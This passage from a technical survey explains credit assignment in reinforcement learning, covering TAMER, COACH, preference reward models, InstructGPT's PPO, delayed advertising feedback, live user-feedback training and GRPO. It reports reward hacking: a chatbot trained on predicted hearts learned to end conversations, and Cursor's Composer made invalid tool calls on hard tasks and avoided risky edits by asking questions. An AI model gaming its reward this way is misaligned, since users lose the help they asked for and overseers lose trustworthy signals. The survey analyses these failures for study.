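The program compares the press with the average of its predictions for these actions, weighted by credit. If it predicted 0.2, 0.4 and 0 for the last three rows and the trainer's press counts as 1, the weighted average is 0.2 and the error is 0.8. Each action's features affect the correction in proportion to that action's credit. An eligibility trace would have given the most credit to the latest action, which the trainer could not yet have reacted to. Both methods assign credit by timing alone, so a bad action next to a good one gets some of the praise, and the program needs further presses to tell them apart.

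Nineteen people trained cars this way. On average, their cars did better than one version of Sarsa($\lambda$) throughout 20 attempts. Over the first five attempts, they also did better than a second version, which the researchers had tuned for longer training. *Deep TAMER* (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep network. People trained the network to play the Atari game Bowling, and after seven minutes it scored higher than they did.

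TAMER relies on the trainer to judge the long-term effects of each action. If the trainer praises the car only when it reaches the top, the praise is an ordinary delayed reward, and TAMER cannot pass it back to the earlier actions. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that TAMER learns a bad policy from such feedback.

### Praise as an advantage

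TAMER also assumes that the same action in the same situation deserves the same feedback, whatever the learner usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was bad, alright or good at the task, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third round every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of this route averaged 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if alright and −10.8 if good.

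An action's advantage can change sign in this way because it depends on the learner's current policy. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle action has an advantage of about 0.5 when the learner nearly always takes the worst action, and about −0.5 once it nearly always takes the best. The best action's advantage shrinks as the learner improves, as in the two-choice task. This would explain why trainers give less praise over time, although fatigue may also contribute.

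The experiment only partly supports this. When a dog had taken the alright route all along, repeating that route had an advantage of about 0, but participants punished the dog. They may have been punishing its failure to improve.

MacGlashan and colleagues based COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea, with a person replacing the critic. COACH updates the policy's weights as REINFORCE does, but multiplies each action's update by the person's feedback on that action instead of by the return minus a baseline. When the feedback equals the advantage on average, this update follows the gradient of the expected return, and the policy converges to a local optimum.

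A robot that treated the press as a reward would behave differently. Suppose a trainer gives it +1 for every step towards a ball and nothing for a step away. If the robot maximised its total reward, it could step back and forth forever, earning +1 on every second step. Earlier studies had found learners exploiting human feedback in loops like this. COACH doesn't add up future praise, so it gives the robot no incentive to step back and earn more.

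MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, COACH applied each press to the action from six steps earlier, and an eligibility trace extended it to actions before that. For presses of +1 and −1, the trace faded by 5% a step, so its weight halved in about half a second. For a special +4 press, the trace faded by only 0.01% a step, so an action from two minutes earlier got about 70% of full credit. The trainer could choose to praise a single movement or nearly everything the robot had done in the session.

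With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three that did not involve combining simpler behaviours, and it sometimes forgot what it had learned. In one test of TAMER, the trainer used many rapid button presses to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, and later praised it with a single press for doing so. One press was less feedback than TAMER had predicted, so its prediction for staying still fell below its prediction for moving forward, and the robot drove off. In COACH, any praise makes the praised action more likely.

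This small demonstration had one trainer, who was also one of the researchers. The right delay depends on the task and the person, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports success with a delay of just over a second. COACH also depends on people giving the kind of feedback it was designed for. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* finds that COACH can behave suboptimally when the feedback is a reward, a comment on the policy or even an advantage, and proves that a modified version converges for all three.

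### Comparing short clips

TAMER and COACH need a person to watch the learner while it trains, which isn't practical when it needs thousands of hours of experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reduced the human work by training a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would judge behaviour. An ordinary RL algorithm then trained the policy on the predicted rewards, and people judged less than 1% of the policy's behaviour.

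The person watched two clips of the learner's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give them consistent scores. The reward model predicts a reward $\hat r$ for each moment and adds these up over the clip. It then uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to predict the person's choice:

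$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(A_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(A_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(B_t)}$$

Here $A_t$ and $B_t$ are what the learner observed and did at moment $t$ of clips A and B. The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two sums, just as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. Suppose the predicted rewards are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 for the three moments of clip A, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 for those of clip B. The sums are 1.5 and 0.5, so A's predicted chance of being chosen is 73%.

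The person judges whole clips, but the model has to assign a reward to each moment. If the person chooses A, the error is $1 - 0.73 = 0.27$. Training then pushes the predicted reward up for every moment of A and down for every moment of B, all with the same strength, 0.27. A single comparison therefore doesn't show which moment made A better. The model learns that by fitting many comparisons at once. If clips that contain a good landing win with or without a run-up, and clips with only a run-up lose, the model fits the choices best by assigning most of the reward to the landing. REINFORCE similarly learned which of the two choices mattered by averaging over many runs.

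Longer clips give the person more context, but the reward model must then divide each judgement among more moments. Christiano and colleagues found that comparing longer clips taught the model more per clip but less per frame. On the robotics tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing the same number of clips. The RL algorithm still had to assign credit across delays longer than a clip.

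In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons per task nearly matched RL trained on the true reward. In seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 comparisons per game learned substantially in most of them, though often less than agents trained on the true score. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, a task for which the researchers had no reward function. Each result with real human judgements came from a single training run, so small differences between games mean little.

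Human judgements sometimes worked better than the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, a learner earns points by passing other cars, which it rarely does when exploring at random. The human judges also preferred clips in which it was getting closer to passing a car, so it had something to learn from sooner. But in Q\*bert, the learner never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are hard to judge.

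The reward model also has to keep learning as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

### What ideal comparisons can determine

More comparisons reduce the uncertainty about each step's reward but may never remove it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what can be learned from unlimited data. Suppose a person sees everything that affects the return, compares every possible pair of complete runs, and always chooses with the probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula. These probabilities determine the return of every run up to a constant, but in general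 not the reward of each step.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* why ideal comparisons are enough to find the best policy. Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so the choices reveal the difference between any two runs. Adding the same constant to every return changes neither these differences nor the best policy. They also study people who see only part of what happened, for whom this guarantee can fail.

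The rewards of single steps remain uncertain because different reward functions can give a run the same total. Suppose a run is worth 1 if the player picks up a key and opens a door with it. One reward function gives 1 for opening the door. Another gives 0.6 for picking up the key and 0.4 for opening the door, but subtracts 0.6 if the run ends with the key unused.

| Run | Reward for the door only | Reward for the key and the door |
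|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key and opens the door | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 |
| Picks up the key but never opens the door | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 |
| Never picks up the key | 0 | 0 |

Each complete run has the same return under both functions, so comparing complete runs cannot distinguish them. The second function uses *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\gamma = 1$, and $\Phi$ is 0.6 while the player holds an unused key and 0 otherwise. The two functions have the same best policy, but the second is easier to learn from because part of the reward comes earlier, as in RUDDER.

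Short clips could in principle reveal more. Under the first function, a clip of the player only picking up the key is worth no more than a clip of the player wandering about. Under the second, it is worth 0.6 more. But this works only if people judge what happens in the clip and ignore what it makes possible later. Someone who knows about the door would probably prefer the clip with the key in either case. The reward model would then assign some of the reward to picking up the key, even if the person cares only about the door.

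### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied reward modelling to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They first trained it on answers written by hired labellers. The labellers then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

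From these rankings the researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion weights, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The model gives a single score $r(x, y)$ to the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, whereas Christiano's model predicted a reward for each moment and added up the rewards. The RL algorithm then has to divide the score among the tokens. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far.

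The score arrives with the last token, but every token also brings a penalty for drifting from the original model, meaning the model as it was before RL. As *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) spells out for a similar system, the reward for token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens is

$$r_t = -\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

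where $y_{<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. A token that has become more likely than it was originally costs something, and one that has become less likely earns a small bonus. On average this is a penalty, called the KL penalty, and it discourages the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$.

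### Advantages for a four-token answer

A value network, which starts as a copy of the reward model, predicts the total reward still to come after each token. Ouyang and colleagues turned these predictions into advantages with a method from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, who had used it to teach simulated robots to run. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the TD errors $\delta$ from the current action onwards, giving later ones less weight:

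$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, each action's advantage is its own TD error, as in a one-step actor-critic. With $\lambda = 1$, it is the actual return from that point minus the predicted value, as in REINFORCE with a learned baseline. Schulman and colleagues considered bias worse than variance because more data can average out noise but cannot correct an estimate that is wrong on average. A $\lambda$ below 1 introduces bias only when the value network is inaccurate.

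Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers "It is Canberra.", which is four tokens including the full stop. The reward model scores the answer 1. The value network predicts 0.4 until the city's name appears and 0.9 afterwards. The policy gives "Canberra" a probability of 74%, up from 10% in the original model, so this token's penalty is $0.02 \times \ln 7.4 = 0.04$. The probabilities of the other tokens have not changed. InstructGPT did not discount later rewards, so $\gamma = 1$.

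| Token | Reward | Value before the token | TD error ($\lambda = 0$) | Advantage, $\lambda = 0.95$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.501 | 0.56 |
| is | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.527 | 0.56 |
| Canberra | −0.04 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.555 | 0.56 |
| . | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The advantages are easiest to calculate backwards from the last token. The full stop comes last, so its advantage equals its TD error, $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. "Canberra" has a TD error of $-0.04 + 0.9 - 0.4 = 0.46$, so with $\lambda = 0.95$ its advantage is $0.46 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.555$. Each earlier token has a TD error of 0, so its advantage is 95% of the next token's.

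With $\lambda = 0$, nearly all the credit goes to the word that answered the question. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the two opening words get almost as much, although they would have been just as good before "Sydney". When the model answers "Sydney" and gets a low score, the same two words get the blame, so over many answers the credit and blame roughly cancel.

If the value network is untrained and predicts 0.4 everywhere, one-step errors credit only the last action, as they did with the untrained critic in the two-choice task. The full stop gets an advantage of 0.6 and "Canberra" gets −0.04, so training makes the right answer slightly less likely. With $\lambda = 0.95$, "Canberra" gets 0.53 instead. But in a longer answer, a token 100 places before the end gets only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, of the last token's TD error. Assigning credit well to the opening of a long answer therefore depends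 on an accurate value network, and according to Zhang, researchers still debate how accurate these networks are for text.

PPO then uses the advantages to update the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. PPO increases the average over all tokens of

$$\min\Big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,\hat A_t\Big)$$

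where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Once the probability of "Canberra" has risen by a fifth, from 74% to about 89%, this answer gives no reason to raise it further. The clipping applies only within one round of updates, whereas the KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from the original model over the whole of training.

The resulting models were much better at following instructions. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Some of this gain came from the written examples, but labellers preferred the models trained with PPO to those trained on the examples alone. Ouyang and colleagues did not compare different ways of dividing the score among tokens, so their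 results don't show how much the value network contributed.

RL also made the models worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension. In the smallest model, even raising $\beta$ to 2, a hundred times its usual value, did not fix this. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text largely fixed the problem.

In 2026, training on human preferences is one of several stages. The others include the two newer kinds of RL that Zhang describes, one rewarding answers that a program can check and the other rewarding tasks completed over many turns.

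## Learning from users of live services, 2013 to 2026

OpenAI paid labellers to rank the answers it gave them. A live service has far more users than any company has labellers, but most users never say what they thought, and those who do may take weeks. The service also has no record of how users would have responded to something it didn't show them. Advertisers faced these problems long before anyone trained a chatbot on its users' reactions.

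### No sale yet

An advertising system learns within seconds whether someone clicked on an ad, but may take weeks to learn whether the click led to a *conversion*, meaning a sale or another action the advertiser wanted. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) cites data from the advertising company Criteo in which 35% of conversions came within an hour and about 13% more than two weeks after the ad.

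A system that waits 30 days before labelling a click always learns from month-old behaviour. If it counts every click as a failure until a sale arrives, it underestimates how often ads lead to sales, most of all for the newest ads. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) describes this trade-off. Advertisers can make the same mistake when they read their results, so Google's *Find out how long it takes for your customers to convert* warns them that recent figures may look weak because some customers have not bought yet.

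Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, separated the question of whether a sale will happen from the question of when. In his model, which Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, restate, a click leads to a sale with probability $p$. The delay before a sale follows an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda$, so it averages $1/\lambda$. Both numbers can depend on the user and the ad. The probability that a click has produced no sale by age $a$ is

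$$P(\text{no sale by age } a) = (1-p) + p\,e^{-\lambda a}$$

The first term covers people who will never buy, and the second covers people who will buy later. The second term divided by the total is the chance that a sale is still to come.

Suppose 20% of people who click eventually buy, after five days on average. If a click has produced no sale after one day, the chance that it still will is 17%, down only slightly from 20%. After ten days the chance is 3.3%, and after thirty it is 0.06%. The model can therefore treat an old click without a sale as a failure, but it learns almost nothing from a day-old click that hasn't led to one yet.

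This can reverse a comparison between two ads. Suppose the old ad got 1,000 clicks more than a month ago, which led to 150 sales. The new ad got 1,000 clicks yesterday, which have led to 36 sales so far. Only 18% of eventual sales arrive within a day, so the new ad's clicks count as about 181 complete trials. Its estimated sales rate is $36/181$, or 20%, compared with 15% for the old ad.

The correction depends on knowing the delay. If 38% of people bought after an average of ten days, the new ad would also have about 36 sales after one day. Chapelle's model estimates the share of people who buy and their average delay together. It finds the values that make the observed sales, their delays and the clicks without sales most probable, but it needs older clicks to tell whether buyers are slow or few. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) add in *Handling many conversions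 per click in modeling delayed feedback* that delays differ between advertisers, change over time and often fit no standard distribution.

### What delay costs

A system has to keep choosing ads while it waits for results. *Regret* is the reward that the best single action would have earned over the whole period, minus the reward the system earned. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) proved limits on how much delay adds to regret.

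If each action's rewards keep the same distribution over time, the cost of delay is an added amount:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \le \mathbb{E}[R_n^{\text{no delay}}] + \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[G_i]$$

Here $R_n$ is the regret after $n$ choices, $\Delta_i$ is how much less action $i$ earns on average than the best action, and $G_i$ is the most results for action $i$ that are ever outstanding at once. Suppose one ad sells to 5% of people and another to 3%, and no more than 1,000 results for the worse ad are ever outstanding. Delay then reduces sales by at most $0.02 \times 1{,}000 = 20$, whether the system runs for a week or a year.

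If rewards can change in any way, delay multiplies regret. Joulani and colleagues run several copies of a learner and reuse each copy only after the result of its previous choice has arrived. With at most 99 results outstanding, they need 100 copies, each of which learns from about a hundredth of the data. If regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of choices made, using 100 copies makes regret ten times larger.

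Joulani and colleagues could not show that this was the best possible when the learner sees only the reward of the action it took, and *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) improved on it with a single learner that updates whenever a result comes in. With $K$ actions, $T$ choices and a constant delay of $d$ choices, the learner's regret is of order $\sqrt{(K+d)T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do much better. For ten ads and a delay of 99 choices, that is roughly 3.3 times the regret without delay. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) proved similar limits for tasks with several steps.

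Joulani and colleagues' method for stable rewards assumes that every result eventually arrives. In advertising, the learner receives a message only when there is a sale. Vernade and colleagues point out that a learner that updated only on these messages would give every ad a success rate of 100%. They instead count each past choice as a fraction of a trial, equal to the probability that a sale, if there was one, would have been reported by now, as in the example of the new ad.

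Many systems also stop recording sales after a fixed period. If all ads have the same delays, this lowers their recorded purchase rates by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. But suppose 10% of people who click on a sofa ad buy a sofa, and four in ten of those buyers do so before the cut-off. If 6% of people who click on a sock ad buy socks, all on the day they click, the records will show a rate of 4% for the sofa ad and 6% for the sock ad.

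### Outcomes for the action taken

Even when every result arrives at once, a log shows only what happened after the action the service chose. Suppose a shop shows ad A to 90% of its regular customers and 10% of its new visitors, and ad B to the rest:

| | Ad A shown | Sales from A | Ad B shown | Sales from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 regular customers | 900 | 90 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 new visitors | 100 | 2 | 900 | 27 |
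| Total | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 | 39 |

Ad B sold better than ad A to both groups, with 12% against 10% among regulars and 3% against 2% among new visitors. A seems more than twice as good overall because the shop showed it mostly to regulars, who buy more.

*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by dividing each outcome by the probability $p_i$ with which the service chose the action it took. The estimated value of always taking action $a$ is

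$$\hat V(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,a_i = a} \frac{r_i}{p_i}$$

where $n$ counts all visits, including those on which the service did something else. A visit that would earn $r_i$ under action $a$ enters the sum with probability $p_i$ and then counts as $r_i/p_i$, so on average it contributes $r_i$. Here A's value is $(90/0.9 + 2/0.1)/2{,}000 = 6\%$ and B's is $(12/0.1 + 27/0.9)/2{,}000 = 7.5\%$. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues build the same weights into their learner, dividing each late result by the probability its action had when the learner chose it.

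The method fails for actions that the service never tried. If the shop had shown regular customers only ad A, the estimate for B would be $(27/0.9)/2{,}000 = 1.5\%$, whether B would have sold to all the regulars or none. As with the agent that always followed a hidden coin toss, a longer log would not help, because the untried action had no chance of being chosen.

Actions the service rarely tries cause a milder problem. If an action has a probability of 0.001, a single sale counts as 1,000, so the estimate depends heavily on luck. To learn from its logs, a service therefore has to give a reasonable probability to every action it might later favor, and record that probability at the time.

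### Early signals for late outcomes

When an outcome arrives late, a service can train on a *proxy*, something that comes sooner and tends to go with the outcome. Clicks, for example, are a proxy for sales. But if an ad attracts curious people who won't buy, a system trained on clicks will show that ad more, even though those clicks don't lead to sales.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose heart reactions as a proxy for whether new users of Meta's chatbot would still be using it in their second week. Users whose share of heart reactions on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may both send more hearts and stay longer.

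Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot that they had not trained directly on hearts, the model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. They then trained the chatbot on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. In a live test, the version with the most weight on predicted hearts got 28% more hearts.

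However, its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often send a heart as they leave, so in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model had learned this link, so training rewarded ending conversations. Hearts were chosen as a sign that people would come back, but the test measured hearts, so it doesn't show whether more people did.

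The 0.95 correlation did not predict this. It showed that hearts could be used to rank chatbots that had not been trained to get them. Training chatbots on predicted hearts changed the behaviour that had made the prediction reliable.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of another production chatbot, found a credit assignment error in thumbs-up reactions. Users often gave no reaction to a clarifying question and then gave a thumbs-up to the answer that followed. A reward model trained on these reactions therefore credited only the answer, and scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. The researchers used this model to help rank candidate answers but chose not to use it as a reward for RL.

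A system can also skip the reward model and train directly on live signals from users. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compared the two methods for a video recommender. Training on live signals raised watch time by 0.61%, and training on a reward model raised it by 0.54%. The report argues that live signals are harder to exploit because they come from real users, but watch time is only a proxy for whether people are glad they watched.

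### Cursor's live training

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, first trained on live behaviour with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

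$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should stay silent when that chance is below 25%. Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together these figures mean that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, while users had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's model for editing code and running commands at a user's request. Cursor collects billions of tokens from use of the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, and releases the new version if tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because policy gradients need data from the current policy, and data from older versions makes it easier to push a behaviour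 past the point where it helps.

Cursor ran a live A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. It reported that edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The company did not publish the number of users or the margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the smaller changes are.

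The training also went wrong in two ways. The first involved tool calls, which Composer uses for tasks such as reading a file. Cursor initially discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never brought a negative reward.

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a discarded example changes nothing. On easy tasks, where valid calls succeed 90% of the time, they earn 0.8 on average, so training strengthens them. On hard tasks, where they succeed 20% of the time, they earn −0.6, so training weakens them. Invalid calls therefore become more likely on hard tasks, even though no update ever rewards one. With 100 tasks of each kind, the training data would then look much better while the model got worse:

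| | Valid calls on all tasks | Invalid calls on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 110 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| Success rate in the training data | 55% | 90% |

Cursor fixed this by including the invalid calls as failures.

In the second failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Part of its reward came from the code it wrote, so it got no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward function.

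In both cases, the policy's actions determined which outcomes Cursor recorded. An advertiser who waits will usually see a late sale, but waiting would not have produced a score for a discarded call or an unwritten edit. Inverse-probability weighting could not have corrected the data either, because the probability of recording an invalid call's result was zero.

*Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies this situation in general, using a model in which the learner receives either a reward or a mark showing that the reward was not observed. The learner's actions can affect which it gets. In one example, it must press a button, which carries a small penalty, before it can see any rewards. A missing reward differs from a sparse one, because a learner that sees a reward of zero still knows that the action earned nothing. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) also distinguishes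 missing rewards from ordinary partial observability, where the hidden part is the state.

An invalid call is useless, so it is right to replace its missing reward with a penalty. A clarifying question may save an hour's work or waste a minute, depending on what follows, so no fixed reward is right for it. Thumbs-up reactions gave such questions too little credit, and Cursor's reward function made them too attractive. A fixed reward works better for Tab, which gets 0 for showing nothing, because a programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing, whereas a Composer user has asked for something.

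Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when a model doesn't help them. That depends on users' dissatisfaction affecting the reward, and in these two cases it didn't affect it enough to stop the behaviour. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result.

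### One reward for several searches

Sometimes a service takes several actions at once and measures only their combined result. At the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, a language model rewrites a user's search as five different queries, each of which retrieves some ads. The system pools the ads, ranks them and auctions the available places. In *CASI*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how much each query contributed to the value of the result.

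One of their examples has a single place and two queries. The first finds an ad worth 10 and the second finds an ad worth 9, so using both queries is worth 10. There are several ways to credit them:

| Rule | First query | Second query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the query on its own | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Loss if the query is removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

The Shapley value averages what a query adds over every order in which the queries could join the set. The first query adds 10 if it comes first and $10 - 9 = 1$ if it comes second, which averages 5.5. For a set $A$ of $m$ queries, the credit of query $i$ is

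$$c_i = \sum_{S \subseteq A \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[R(S \cup \{i\}) - R(S)\big]$$

where $R(S)$ is the value of using only the queries in $S$.

A log contains $R$ only for the full set of queries, but a set of five has 31 non-empty subsets. CASI stores the ads that each query retrieved, combines them for every subset of queries, and estimates each subset's value with a fixed scoring system. If the scoring is accurate, this fills in the outcomes of actions that the service never took. CASI then subtracts the set's average credit from each query's credit, which gives +0.5 and −0.5 in the example. It scales and limits these differences, then adds them to the advantage that all the queries share.

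All three rules would give the same credit if queries never overlapped. Cheng and colleagues replayed the auction with every subset of queries for 1,200 requests and found that 64% of query pairs were worth less together than the sum of their separate values.

They then trained the model five times with each method and replayed the auction on 1,000 new requests. The average values were:

| Training | Value in replayed auctions |
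|---|---|
| Starting model, before RL | 60.3 |
| Same reward for all five queries | 43.3 |
| Credit for each query on its own | 55.0 |
| CASI | 66.7 |

Only CASI improved on the starting model. The poor result for the shared reward is odd, because a shared reward, though noisy, pushes the policy towards higher reward on average. The mismatch between training, which used the scoring system's estimates, and the test, which replayed the auction, may explain it. The two agreed only 59% of the time on whether adding a query helped or hurt, so a policy could improve by one measure and get worse by the other.

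It is also unclear how much of CASI's gain comes from the Shapley rule. The rule's credits matched those from replayed auctions slightly better than credits calculated for each query separately, with a typical similarity of 0.42 against 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match. With a different scoring system, the two rules did equally well. In a week-long live test on 10% of traffic, the CASI model raised the company's measure of value to advertisers by 3.51%. The test compared it only with the system already in use, so it doesn't show whether a simpler way of dividing the credit would have done as well.

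## One score for a whole answer or a score for each step, 2022 to 2026

A language model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers a maths problem. A program compares the answer with the correct one and returns a single reward of 1 or 0. One wrong substitution can make the answer wrong even when every other step is sound, so a method that identifies the important tokens should learn faster than one that treats all tokens alike.

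Methods that give every token the same credit often do as well as methods that divide credit among tokens. DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with uniform credit, and reported in January 2025 that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 71%. Either dividing credit matters less than it seems to, or value networks, the usual tool for dividing it, work so badly that removing them does little harm.

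### Comparing answers to the same question

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that training on human preferences does not need the value network that InstructGPT had used. A reward model scores only finished answers, and adding a token to a text has no random consequences. They therefore treated the whole answer as one action and trained the model with REINFORCE. For a baseline, they used the model's other answers to the same prompt. With $k$ answers, the advantage of answer $i$ is

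$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

This is the *leave-one-out* baseline, and the method is called RLOO. Leaving out the answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that answer, so the update is correct on average (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

Ahmadian and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in dialogues. GPT-4 then compared the results with reference texts, and preferred the trained model's text this often:

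| Method | Summaries | Dialogue (Pythia model) | Dialogue (Llama model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Learned baseline for each token, no bootstrapping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE on whole answers, average past reward as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO with four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The two middle rows are close, so a separate baseline for each token did not help here. In PPO, the reward fell steadily as the researchers lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0, which made the advantages depend more on the value network's predictions. Ahmadian and colleagues think noise matters less here than in games because a pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step.

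PPO's very low scores on dialogue are harder to interpret. With the Llama model, PPO's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that something besides credit assignment went wrong. RLOO also learned from four answers per prompt, so REINFORCE trained on single answers is the fairer comparison with PPO.

### GRPO and the eight answers

Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a similar method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). They dropped the value network because it is usually about as large as the policy, and because it is hard to train one to be accurate at every token when only the last token gets a score. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

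$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

Every token in answer $i$ gets this advantage, and PPO's clipped update then uses it to adjust the model's weights. With 64 answers per question, GRPO raised a 7-billion-weight model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

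Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2 \times 6}/8 = 0.433$.

| | RLOO | Reward minus group average | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two correct answers | 0.857 | 0.75 | 1.732 |
| Each of the six wrong answers | −0.286 | −0.25 | −0.577 |

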